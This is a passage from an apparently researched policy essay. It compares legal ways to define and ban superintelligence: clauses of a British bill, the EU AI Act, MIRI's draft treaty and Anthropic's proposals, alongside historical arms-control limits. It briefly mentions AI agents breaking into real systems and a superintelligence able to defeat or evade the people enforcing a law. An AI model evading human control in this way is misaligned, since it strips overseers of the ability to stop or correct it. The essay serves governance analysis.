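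Clause 7 also excludes good intentions as a defence. Otherwise the offence would apply to almost nobody, because most people who want to build a superintelligence expect it to do great good. English law already separates intention from motive, so someone who kills a dying relative out of pity has still committed murder. The clause also stops a company from pleading that it followed a voluntary safety code. This matters more in practice, because the leading AI companies' safety frameworks are largely voluntary codes. A promise to build a superintelligence carefully doesn't reassure Sobel and ControlAI, because they believe nobody knows how to control one.

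The rules on recklessness follow the same reasoning. A court must consider any extra precautions the accused took, except those designed to manage the risks of a superintelligence rather than prevent its development. If a laboratory spent half its budget on making a superintelligent system obedient, the court would therefore disregard that effort when deciding guilt, though a judge might consider it in sentencing.

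A person is reckless under clause 8 if there was a substantial risk that their activities could develop or facilitate ASI, and they either failed to give that risk due consideration or went ahead despite it. The prosecutor must also show that a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would have acted differently. The test covers people who never thought about the risk. English courts applied a similar test to criminal damage until 2003, when the House of Lords quashed the convictions of two boys, aged 11 and 12, who had lit newspapers behind a shop and caused about £1 million of damage. A conviction in such cases now requires that the defendant was aware of the risk. Parliament can choose a different test for a new crime, and clause 8 is more lenient than the old test because it compares the accused with someone equally expert, so a hobbyist might be acquitted where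 a leading laboratory would not.

### Proving it in time

In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome*, the lawyer Katalina Hernández (2025) objects to proposals to ban whatever AI could lead to human extinction. She argues that such a ban takes effect too late, because if extinction is what proves that a system was illegal, nobody will be left to enforce the law.

She would rather ban things that come earlier and are easier to measure, as she thinks nuclear agreements do. Her examples include 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. The plutonium and uranium figures are quantities that international inspectors use to plan their checks, not legal limits on what a country may hold. For AI, she suggests, purely as illustrations, the abilities to replicate autonomously, acquire resources on a large scale and deceive systematically.

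Her objection is decisive against a law that applies only after a disaster. It applies less to clause 3 and MIRI's definition, because a system can meet them before it has hurt anyone. But it would be hard to prove that a system meets them. Nobody can test whether a system could overpower the police by letting it try, so a prosecutor would have to rely on tests of separate skills and on experts who disagree. A system that plainly met clause 3 would also, by definition, be able to defeat or evade the people enforcing the law.

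A charge of intentional development doesn't require a finished system. If a company tells investors that it is building a machine able to outmatch any government, the police can act on the first day. Most companies would say they want a safe superintelligence. Their lawyers could argue that a safe system can't overpower anybody, so the company isn't trying to build an ASI system as clause 3 defines it. The prosecutor would reply that clause 3 concerns what a system is able to do, and an obedient system may be as capable as a rebellious one. The prosecutor probably has the stronger argument, unless the company can point to a physical or technical limit on the system's powers.

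Hernández was partly answering *What could a policy banning AGI look like*, in which TsviBT wondered whether a fuzzy definition was really a problem when the law is full of them. She accepts that courts can cope with an unclear line between murder and manslaughter, but only because society survives the mistakes. She expects companies to treat an AI ban as multinationals treat tax law, staying technically legal while defeating most of its purpose. Her prediction assumes that the penalties would be fines, as in the EU's AI Act. The prison sentences in the British and American bills should make executives more careful about conduct that might be illegal, although a vague definition makes it harder to convict them.

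In the discussion that followed, published as *Most “AGI ban” proposals define AGI by outcome*, one reader replied that a slogan doesn't have to contain the legal definition. Americans campaigned for a ban on "assault weapons", and the resulting law included technical details such as a limit on magazines holding more than ten rounds. Hernández agreed that campaigners should keep talking about extinction. Drafters would still have to find a comparably specific technical criterion for AI.

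### Fair notice

People should be able to work out what a criminal law forbids before they act. In the United States, judges can strike down a vague criminal statute under the constitutional guarantee of due process. The Supreme Court held in *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926) that a law is too vague if people of ordinary intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning". In later decisions, judges also worried that such a law lets police and prosecutors choose their targets.

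The American bill's ban on systems able to disempower humanity might face a challenge like the one in *Johnson v. United States* (2015). In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a provision that lengthened sentences for people previously convicted of crimes posing "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had been assessing the risk of an imagined typical version of each crime, and they couldn't agree on what was typical. The Court said juries can generally apply a phrase like "substantial risk" to a defendant's actual conduct. A jury in an AI case would also be judging actual conduct, but it would still have to imagine the catastrophe.

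*Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) is more encouraging for drafters. An Illinois village required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs", and a shop challenged the rule as vague. The Supreme Court upheld it. The Court reasoned that a business can ask officials what a rule means, and that vagueness is less unfair when the law punishes only people who knew what they were doing. But the shop risked a fine of at most $500. Judges tolerate less vagueness in a criminal law, and some violations of the American AI bill carry up to 20 years in prison.

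The European principle of legality is similar. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids punishment without law, which means that people must be able to foresee what is criminal, with a lawyer's help if necessary. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), a supermarket manager had sold products such as vitamin C that French courts treated as medicines, which only pharmacies could sell. The European Court of Human Rights rejected his complaint that the definition of a medicine was too vague, partly because it expects people in business to take special care over legal risks. It would probably be even less receptive to such a complaint from an AI company with its own legal department.

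If a challenge succeeded, an American court could refuse to enforce the provision, but a British court that couldn't interpret the Act in line with the Convention could only declare the two incompatible. The Act would then stay in force until Parliament changed it.

### Giving developers more certainty

Fault requirements such as recklessness make a vague definition less unfair, because they protect a developer who made a reasonable mistake. Hernández prefers strict liability, under which a company is liable whatever it knew or intended. Strict liability makes sense for the precise thresholds she wants, since a company can measure how close it is to them. But combined with clause 3, it would punish people for misjudging a question that experts can't settle.

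The British bill also restricts precursors, which are easier to recognise than a superintelligence but have ambiguities of their own. Official guidance could help with the remaining ambiguities, but the draft only requires the Home Secretary to publish guidance on what should make a supplier of computing power suspect a customer, not on what counts as an ASI system.

A developer would get the most certainty from an advance ruling. American companies unsure about antitrust law can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would take them to court. The British draft has no such procedure. The Home Secretary can order a developer to suspend an activity and must give grounds, but a developer who has received no order can't assume its work is allowed. Parliament could easily add a procedure, but every cautious laboratory would then apply, and officials would have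 to understand each project well enough to answer. The procedure would start to work like a licence for developers whose work is close to what the ban covers. A ruling would also go out of date quickly, because further training can change what a model can do.

The draft makes some allowance for accidents. It requires a self-reporting scheme, so that fear of prosecution doesn't stop people who took the prescribed precautions from reporting an unintended result. But the Act comes into force three months after the bill becomes law, and the Home Secretary has six months from that same date to create the scheme. For up to three months, a developer who got a dangerous result by accident might have no protection for reporting it.

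### The government's reasons

More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham in September to support the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Figueiredo reports that the government was still considering narrower measures on national security.

The government's reasons are clearer from its responses to related proposals. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that when peers asked for a power to shut down a rogue model, a spokesperson replied that blocking models in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. Officials added that any new measures would have to be proportionate. The point about other countries applies equally to a national ban, which is why the bill would also oblige the government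 to seek an international one.

The day before Sobel introduced the bill, Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament about the summer's incidents, in which AI agents had broken into real systems (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). He thought existing security practices and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them. If he is right, better security is a more direct remedy for such incidents than a ban, though it may not work against a system that can defeat the security services.

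The definition itself has had less attention. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records a minister's answer that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" around AGI and ASI, which is at least a reason to be careful about putting either term in a criminal statute. Critics such as Reason have aimed their complaints about breadth mainly at the American bill, but the cyberattack and the jamming system show that clause 3 is open to the same complaint.

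The bill's second reading was set for Friday 13 November. The Commons usually deals with backbenchers' bills on Fridays and often runs out of time for them. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* had predicted that the bill would get little further without government support. There seems to be no public report of a debate or vote that day.

By the end of the month, Burnham's view of the danger was much closer to that of the bill's supporters. He warned of AI systems that could build themselves without human control. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced his call for an international agreement that humans must always retain control over AI. This requirement is also an outcome test, and anyone who turns it into law will have to define "control".

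### What the small laboratory is doing, and what might follow

The laboratory in the test case is training a downloaded model to run AI experiments by itself. Its staff intend only to speed up their research, but under the British bill the design of the work is enough to make it facilitation. The model can't overpower a police force, let alone humanity, so it falls far short of all the outcome definitions.

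The likely outcome of the work is much harder to establish. A prosecutor alleging recklessness would need to show a substantial risk that the project could at least facilitate ASI. The staff could answer that one small laboratory is very unlikely to be decisive, especially when anyone can download the same model. The prosecutor could reply that facilitating something doesn't require a decisive contribution, and that a model that does useful research will keep producing improvements for as long as it runs. Expert witnesses would probably disagree, as AI researchers already do.

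The comparison with a reasonable person might then decide the case. A team of newcomers who knew little about the risks would have a fairly good defence, while a team that had left a leading AI company would not. If both teams ran the same experiments on the same model, a jury could convict only the team that knew more.

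## Combining the methods and deciding who moves the line

Compute limits miss small but capable models, and capability tests come too late to stop the training, so most of the bills and draft treaties use more than one method. MIRI's draft treaty (Scher et al.) relies mainly on compute limits, but it would also let its technical body pause an approved training run that showed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors".

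Drafters who combine two tests have to say whether a project must meet both or only one. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 projects are dangerous. A compute limit catches 8 of the 10, along with 50 harmless projects, and an ability test catches 7, along with 30 harmless ones. If the two tests make unrelated mistakes, a law that requires both will cover five or six dangerous projects and one or two harmless ones. A law that requires only one will cover about nine dangerous projects and nearly 80 harmless ones. People who think a single missed project could be fatal will want the law that requires only one, and they will then need some way to exempt the harmless projects it covers.

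One way to combine the methods is a presumption, where the law treats an easily measured fact as proof of danger unless the developer shows otherwise. Compute can also play a weaker role, serving only as evidence. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that even where no statute sets a limit, a court could consider the size of a training run when deciding whether a company should have foreseen a harm.

### Who has to prove what

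Under the EU's AI Act, a developer whose model passes 10²⁵ operations has two weeks to notify the European Commission. In the same notice, it can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Act ties systemic risk to abilities that match those of the most advanced models, so the developer's best argument is probably that its model is well behind them. The Commission can reject arguments it finds poorly supported without proving that the model is dangerous.

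For a model below the limit, the Commission has to show that it poses a systemic risk. The Commission can designate the model on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists, but it must base the decision on the criteria in the Act's Annex XIII. These include the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results, the model's autonomy and the number of users. The annex sets a figure for only one criterion, presuming that a model has a high impact on the EU's market once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it. It has no rule for weighing the criteria against each other, so a developer at 5×10²⁴ operations can't be sure whether to expect designation. But the heavier duties begin only after the decision, so the developer isn't punished for guessing wrong. From six months after the decision, it can ask the Commission to reconsider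 if it has new reasons.

MIRI's presumption is much harsher. Article II presumes that AI development aims at superintelligence if it breaks the treaty's training limits without the technical body's authorisation. An accusing government would have to prove only what the developers did, and the text gives the developers no chance to prove that their aim was innocent. This is hard on a university that miscounted its operations, but if the treaty allowed that defence, a government caught with a secret training run could always offer an innocent explanation that other governments could hardly disprove.

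The treaty is less clear about what to presume if the laboratory in the test case never reported its run of 5×10²² operations. The run is large enough to need approval but too small to be banned. Whether the unreported run violates "the limits described in Article IV" depends on whether a duty to get approval counts as a limit. Article IV also lets the technical body exempt some kinds of work, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and presume in the developer's favour that medium-sized runs of those kinds deserve approval.

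ControlAI's British bill combines two presumptions. Recklessness requires a substantial risk, and clause 8(2) presumes one if the work materially improved a precursor skill. Clause 8(3) treats a breach of the official precautions as enough to show, "in the absence of evidence to the contrary", that the developer unreasonably disregarded the risk, provided that the breach is connected with that risk. If a company skips a required data filter and its model becomes meaningfully better at hacking, the prosecutor has a complete case without having to explain how a superintelligence might have resulted.

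Clause 8(2) doesn't mention contrary evidence, so a prosecutor could argue that Parliament meant that presumption to be final. A British court would probably resist this reading, because the European Convention on Human Rights protects the presumption of innocence. In *R v Lambert* (2001), the House of Lords considered a law that required people caught carrying drugs to prove they hadn't known what they were carrying. The maximum sentence was life in prison, and most of the judges thought the accused should only have to raise some evidence, which the prosecutor would then have to disprove. The same reasoning could ease the burden on individuals who use the bill's defence, which requires them to "show" that they didn't intend to take part.

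| Text | Fact that triggers the presumption | What the law presumes | Can the developer rebut it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute above 10²⁵ | Systemic risk | Yes, by persuading the Commission |
| MIRI's treaty | Unauthorised training that breaks the limits | An aim of creating ASI | No way given |
| British bill, clause 8(2) | Material improvement in a precursor skill | Substantial risk | Not stated |
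| British bill, clause 8(3) | Breach of official precautions | Unreasonable disregard of the risk | Yes, with contrary evidence |

A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in autumn 2026 leaves the burden of proof with the government. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the aim was for the Commerce Department to ask a federal court to block a dangerous model, with support from an independent evaluator (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). This approach protects companies from arbitrary decisions, but the government has to gather evidence before it can block a model, and the company may know far more about the model than it does.

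Presumptions based on test results can also discourage testing. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that if dangerous properties trigger a law, developers will have a reason not to look for them. A British company that never measured its model's hacking ability would be harder to convict under clause 8(2) than one that measured it carefully. The Home Secretary could reduce this problem by making the tests compulsory.

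### Changing the limits

Someone also needs the power to update these triggers as the technology changes. The European Commission can amend the compute limit and Annex XIII through a delegated act, which is a law it makes under powers given to it by the EU's legislators. It must consult national experts first. The act then takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months, and either can extend that period to six.

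Steady progress weakens a compute limit only slightly in that time. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, it falls by a factor of 1.3 in three months and 1.7 in six. A sudden advance like the transformer, which reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, would weaken the limit much more. Political disagreement has caused longer delays than the procedure. France and Germany were asking for a higher limit in 2025, and in April 2026 it was still 10²⁵.

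The British bill gives the Home Secretary several powers of this kind. Both Houses of Parliament must approve any new precursor skill. New precursor resources and the official precautions go through a weaker procedure, in which regulations stand unless one House votes against them. That very rarely happens. ControlAI evidently wanted both Houses to approve new banned objectives too, but clause 6(5) requires this only for regulations made under "subsection (5)", which refers to itself, while the power to add objectives is in subsection (4). Read literally, the bill would let a minister use the weaker procedure to create an offence punishable by life imprisonment. A court could correct such an obvious slip, but it would be better for Parliament to fix it first.

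The Home Secretary can add to the bill's list of precursors but can't remove the ones it requires or change the definition of an ASI system. Clause 29 allows an emergency direction to a single developer if the Home Secretary reasonably believes that a precursor skill has reached, or is approaching, a level that threatens national security. The direction can stop the work for up to six months, even if the developer has broken no law, and the Home Secretary can renew it after giving Parliament reasons.

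MIRI's procedure is the fastest. The Director-General of the technical body can change a compute limit immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. A run that a laboratory had started legally might then be above the new limit, and the treaty appears to require the laboratory to stop the run until the technical body lets it resume.

After thirty days the change lapses unless the Executive Council approves it. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, and each has a veto. (Earlier arms treaties also had ways to settle such questions, including a joint commission for missile defences and a special procedure for amending lists of chemicals.)

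If the two governments disagree, the old limit returns. This favours whichever of them wants the looser rule, because a fixed limit gets weaker as methods improve. If the computation needed for a given result falls threefold each year, then after two years of deadlock a developer could do with 10²⁴ operations what used to take 9×10²⁴. The treaty could instead lower the limit every year unless both governments voted to stop it. A deadlock would then favour the stricter side, but everyone would be committed in advance to an estimate of how fast methods will improve.

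### Speed, certainty and capture

Developers lose certainty when officials can act quickly. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models based on "unspecified criteria". Officials can change unpublished criteria without amending a rule, but companies can't plan around criteria they haven't seen.

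Companies also have reason to lobby officials who can change a limit. The companies a limit covers have most of the relevant experts and data, and Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the American government is short of technical expertise. A company might press for a looser limit to protect its own plans, or for a stricter one that would burden smaller rivals. Requiring two governments to agree makes it harder for one company to get its way but makes deadlock more likely.

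A sensible compromise is to let officials act quickly against a single project but require them to move slowly when they change the general rule. The EU's designations and the British emergency directions roughly follow this pattern. MIRI's thirty-day power doesn't, because it changes the limit for everyone. Such a broad power is easier to defend if the danger comes from a newly discovered method that any laboratory could use.

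### Covering the developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of setting limits for models. In their sample wording, a developer is covered if it spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year, or plans to this year. The duties would apply to the company's activities as a whole, and could range from publishing safety information to constant inspections like those at a nuclear power plant.

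Legislators would have to update a trigger based on a company's spending less often than one based on a model's compute, because companies change more slowly than models. OpenAI's o1-mini was almost certainly below the compute limit in California's vetoed SB 1047, although it beat many larger models at programming. A rule based on OpenAI's spending would have covered it, along with whatever the company built next. Officials also wouldn't have to decide whether the compute wasted in a failed training run counts, or whether a cheap model should count as a large one because a large model was used to design it.

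A rule about companies can also deal with dangers that don't come from any one model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or run hundreds of small models as a team. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks, where a failure of internal processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. Regulating products one at a time makes more sense for medicines, which don't usually become more dangerous after they leave the factory.

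The sample wording still contains a functional test. Only "covered" research counts towards the $1 billion, and research is covered if it has the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing broad abilities comparable to a typical human's. The test would hardly matter for OpenAI, which spends far more than the limit. But a carmaker that spent $3 billion on AI could argue for months about how much of it was for general models. Companies might also split their spending among subsidiaries to stay under the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this to be obvious in such a small industry, and banking law already has tests for whether companies are under common control.

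Bommasani and colleagues compared triggers based on the developer, the cost of development, the model and its effects. They were wary of using the developer's size alone, which could cover huge companies that are only trying out AI. A spending test would exclude those companies, but it might still miss a firm like DeepSeek that builds capable models cheaply.

Revenue is a worse measure than spending for new companies, but California's SB 53 uses it to decide who bears most of its duties. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist co-founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars before it had a product. A revenue test would give the company light duties, even though it is named after the technology that the British and American bills would ban. The Frontier Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House, takes into account both revenue and resources, according to WLRN's *With doomsday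 AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That could help, depending on what counts as a resource.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to developers well behind the leaders, and say they have no very good answer. That gap is a serious weakness in a licensing law and probably a fatal one in a ban. A duty to publish reports can reasonably depend on who the developer is, but a superintelligence would be as dangerous built by thirty people as by three thousand. The laboratory in the test case spends about $50,000 on its training run, so a $1 billion test would not cover it, although it would cover the same run at OpenAI.

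### Which developers and training runs Amodei's plan covers

Anthropic's draft bill classed models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier systems. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected that this threshold would eventually cover much smaller start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). His objection had some merit, since tens of models passed that limit.

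On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive published an outline for legislation that would instead set its scope by company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and "pacing the frontier". The law would apply only to frontier companies, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum, so a state could still decide to cover smaller developers.

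The plan would go beyond public releases by requiring those companies to assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) also reports that the government could block training or use under certain conditions. The plan would therefore work somewhat like a licence, although a company could presumably go ahead unless a regulator stopped it.

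Under the speed limit, a company with a much more capable new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next frontier models, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. A company might avoid the wait by releasing many small improvements, none "much" better than the last, unless the agency compared each model with one from several months earlier.

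For the fifth principle, Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on compute. Regulators could block a model that passed a threshold without a matching improvement in safety. So a model could be illegal one year and legal the next because its safeguards had improved, even if its abilities had not changed. Diario TI notes that the essay gives no values for the thresholds, which an agency would set. In October, Cimino said Anthropic was still working out "if or how" Amodei's earlier ideas on pacing could become policy language.

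No level of ability would be permanently off limits under this plan. Greg Casar, who proposed the American ban with Bernie Sanders, replied the same evening that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

### Where the positions part

The disagreements over scope come down to four questions.

1. **Do exact limits reduce disputes?** Scher and colleagues think that numbers prevent arguments over the meaning of words. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies and officials to argue about how to count.
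2. **What does an undefined word permit?** If a law doesn't define "frontier" or "much more capable", a developer can treat doubtful cases as legal, and an official can treat the same cases as forbidden.
3. **Can outsiders judge a project's purpose?** The British bill expects juries to decide what work was designed to do. MIRI's treaty avoids the question for illegal training runs by presuming the worst.
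4. **Can a law separate research from what it leads to?** Amodei would let companies use a new model for safety work during the waiting period, which assumes that they can keep this work apart from making the next model more capable. The British bill makes no such exception for automated AI research, because it treats the research itself as a step towards superintelligence.

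## How exact limits fared for warships, nuclear tests, missiles and chips

Scher and colleagues argue that numerical limits prevent disputes over wording, and they cite caps in earlier treaties, including those on the size of nuclear tests and warships. Critics expect exact limits to lead to disputes over measurement instead, and add that designers would know precisely how far they can go.

The history of limits on cruisers, nuclear tests, new types of missile, missile range and AI chips gives some idea of who is right. These five cases are a good guide to the kind of trouble to expect from exact limits, but not to how often it occurs, since they are well known partly because people quarrelled over them.

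### Cruisers of 10,000 tons

In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited their fleets of battleships. The limits applied to any new warship over 10,000 tons or with guns larger than 8 inches, except aircraft carriers. These figures had little to do with how dangerous a ship was. According to the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*, Britain proposed them so that it could keep ships it already had.

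A ship's weight changes every day as it burns fuel and takes on supplies. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, points out that the signatories therefore needed a consistent way to measure tonnage. They settled on "standard displacement", the weight of a ship with its crew, weapons, ammunition and supplies aboard but without fuel or spare water for the boilers. Leaving out fuel suited Britain and the United States, whose ships had to cross oceans.

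The definition worked fairly well, but the clauses around it left some room for argument. The treaty allowed a country to convert two unfinished battleships into carriers of up to 33,000 tons each. The American conversions, *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, displaced about 36,000 tons each. To justify the excess, the US Navy relied on a separate clause that let countries add 3,000 tons of protection to their existing battleships, and it continued to list both carriers at 33,000 tons.

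Navies quickly treated the cruiser limit as a target. None wanted a cruiser weaker than the treaty allowed, so all five began building ships of about 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. Designers had to fit guns, engines and armour within that weight. France's first two were "virtually unprotected", according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site. The Americans were so careful about weight that their first, *Pensacola*, came out around 900 tons under the limit.

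Other countries secretly exceeded the 10,000-ton limit. Several Italian and Japanese cruisers weighed more than 11,000 tons, and the treaty had no inspectors. After an explosion damaged the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* in 1936, it had to go into a British dock at Gibraltar, where the British could see that it was well over the limit. Britain did not raise the violation publicly. Senator McClure of Idaho later cited the Japanese and Italian violations as a warning about Soviet cheating, in a speech printed in the Congressional Record's *Soviet Violations of Arms Control Agreements* (1984).

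Japan also prepared for more heavily armed ships while the limits still applied. A 1930 treaty restricted the number of cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches, so Japan gave each of its four *Mogami*-class cruisers fifteen guns of exactly that size. Its designers made sure 8-inch turrets would fit in the same places, and the navy swapped them in once Japan had left the treaties. An AI developer could similarly train a model just under a compute limit, planning from the start to improve it later.

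### Nuclear tests of 150 kilotons

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield (explosive energy) above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Soviet diplomat Roland Timerbaev (2007), in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, recalls that the delegations left the number blank in the text for Nixon and Brezhnev to fill in.

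The American arms control agency had recommended a 75-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but his defence secretary insisted overnight on at least 150. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) concludes that Washington probably chose 150 because it would disrupt the American weapons programme least, since foreign seismic stations could have monitored any of the three limits. The limit did not take effect until 1976, which gave both countries almost two years to test larger warheads. Some of the American ones were two to seven times the coming limit. AI companies would have the same reason to finish their largest training runs between the signing of a compute treaty and its start.

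#### Estimating yield from a distance

An underground explosion sends waves through the Earth, and stations thousands of kilometres away can record them. Analysts convert the strength of the waves into a magnitude, then work out the yield from:

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction for local geology

They find A and B from explosions whose yield they already know. The Americans had based theirs on tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the waves' energy. The rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan is cold and old and transmits waves far better, so a Soviet explosion looked larger than an American one of the same size. This problem was already familiar from 1965, when the United States set off an 80-kiloton device on an Alaskan island and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

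Because the scale is logarithmic, a small error in the correction makes a large difference to the estimated yield. The values the United States used were secret, but suppose that B is 0.8 and the Kazakh rock adds 0.4 to the magnitude. An analyst who makes no correction would estimate a legal 150-kiloton test at 474 kilotons, and one who corrects for only half the effect would estimate it at 267.

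Something close to the second mistake happened. In 1977 a scientific panel advising the US Air Force agreed that the estimates needed a correction, but recommended one about half as large as the data suggested because it wanted to be sure not to underestimate Soviet tests. As a result, legal tests near the limit could look like violations.

#### The accusations

The Reagan administration repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of breaking the limit. A 1985 presidential directive, *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements*, called a number of the tests a "likely violation". The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* went further and blamed the correction for geology, complaining that the Carter administration had used it to count tests of around 300 kilotons as legal. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, argued instead that officials had still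 not allowed properly for geology and were wrongly accusing the Soviets.

Officials also misused the margin of error. The government said its estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defence officials told Congress that a test measured at 150 might really have been 300. But a government planning to cheat can't choose which way the error goes. A 300-kiloton test had about one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or less, and the same chance of measuring over 600. Combining three independent methods would have reduced the uncertainty factor from 2 to 1.5.

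Most of the evidence favours Evernden and Marsh. About ten of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above 150 kilotons, and when analysts applied the same method to American tests, roughly as many came out too high. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty* (1990) ruled out any major Soviet violation but could not exclude a few slight ones. Because designers can't predict a yield exactly, the treaty's terms allowed each country one or two slight, accidental breaches a year, under what officials called the "whoops" clause.

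#### The 1990 protocol

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. At the American site, a cable buried near the bomb measured a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, according to van der Vink and Paine, while Soviet seismic instruments measured 140. The US government, which had promoted the cable method as more accurate, then had to explain that its own test had actually been below the limit.

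A new protocol in 1990 kept the 150-kiloton limit but changed how tests were measured. Each side had to share geological data about its test sites, allow inspectors at any test above 35 kilotons, and allow measurements on its territory at any test above 50. To hide a large test in a cavity, a country would now have to make it look smaller than about 35 kilotons, which is much harder than making it look smaller than 150. MIRI's draft treaty has a similar gap between its monitoring threshold, 10²² operations, and its ban, which starts at 10²⁴.

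A compute limit would share part of this measurement problem. Inspectors who can see only a building full of chips have to guess what fraction of their top speed the chips reach, and that guess plays the same role as the geology correction. If they assume 60% and the true figure is 40%, they would estimate a legal run of 8×10²³ operations at 1.2×10²⁴, which is over MIRI's limit. They could calibrate their estimates by watching the same chips do a job of known size. Unlike a bomb designer, a developer can count operations during the run and stop before reaching the limit, so a compute treaty has less need for a "whoops" clause.

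Better instruments might not have settled the test-ban dispute sooner. Van der Vink and Paine argue that American officials prolonged it because they opposed a complete ban on nuclear testing and wanted to avoid negotiating one. A government that disliked a compute treaty could probably find enough uncertainty in compute estimates to prolong a dispute in the same way.

### When a modified missile becomes a new one

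SALT II, signed in 1979, allowed the United States and the Soviet Union one new type of long-range land-based missile each. They could also modernise existing types, so they had to agree how much a missile could change before it counted as a new type. *Two Sticking Points of SALT*, a press article from the 1980s, says this took a good deal of negotiation.

The agreed statements, reproduced in The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, define a new missile by comparison with missiles tested by 1 May 1979. A missile is new if it has a different number of stages or type of fuel, or if its length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight (roughly the weight of the warheads and the equipment that releases them) differs by more than 5%. Without the fixed date, a country could have increased a missile's weight by 5% five times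 in a row and ended up with one 28% heavier.

The same text forbids a "significant increase" in launchers at test ranges and defines "significant" as 15% or more. MIRI's list of restricted research gives no such figure for "significantly", and the British bill gives none for "material".

#### The SS-25

The Soviet Union declared the SS-24 as its new type of missile, then deployed another, the SS-25. Soviet officials called the SS-25 a modified SS-13, a missile from the 1960s that had performed poorly. Caspar Weinberger, the American defence secretary, called the deployment an "unquestionable violation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Missile Violates Ban, U.S. Charges*.

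The American case depended on comparing the throw-weights of the two missiles. But the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that US intelligence admitted its data on the older missile, the SS-13, were spotty, so that figure was the less certain of the two. If analysts put a new missile's throw-weight at 1,000 kg, it is a legal modification only if the old one could carry at least 952 kg. A 10% error in an estimate made many years earlier could therefore change whether the new missile was judged legal.

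The alleged gap was much wider than that. Gertz (1986) reported that the SS-25 carried 50% more than the SS-13. For the Soviet claim to be right, the SS-13's true throw-weight would have had to be about 43% above the American estimate. That seems a large error even for spotty data, although the public never saw the figures.

The White House made a second charge that didn't depend on the SS-13's throw-weight. SALT II required the single warhead on certain existing types of missile to make up at least half of the throw-weight, so that neither side could leave room for extra warheads. American officials said the SS-25 broke this rule even if it was only a modified SS-13.

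Checking the exact figure also depended on a vague clause elsewhere in the treaty. A missile under test sends measurements by radio, and the other country listens in. SALT II prohibited concealment that would "impede verification" but did not ban encryption outright. *SALT Shakers*, another article from the time, explains that both governments wanted to keep the right to encrypt, and that a more precise rule would have revealed what American intelligence could intercept. The Soviet Union encrypted data from the SS-25 tests, and the United States called that a violation too.

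The Senate never approved SALT II, and in 1986 Reagan stopped observing its limits, citing Soviet violations. START, the arms reduction treaty the two governments signed in 1991, improved on SALT II. It banned encryption of most test data and required each side to hand over its recordings. It also relaxed the throw-weight test to a 21% increase combined with a longer first stage, which left more room for measurement error.

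#### Applying the 5% rule to models

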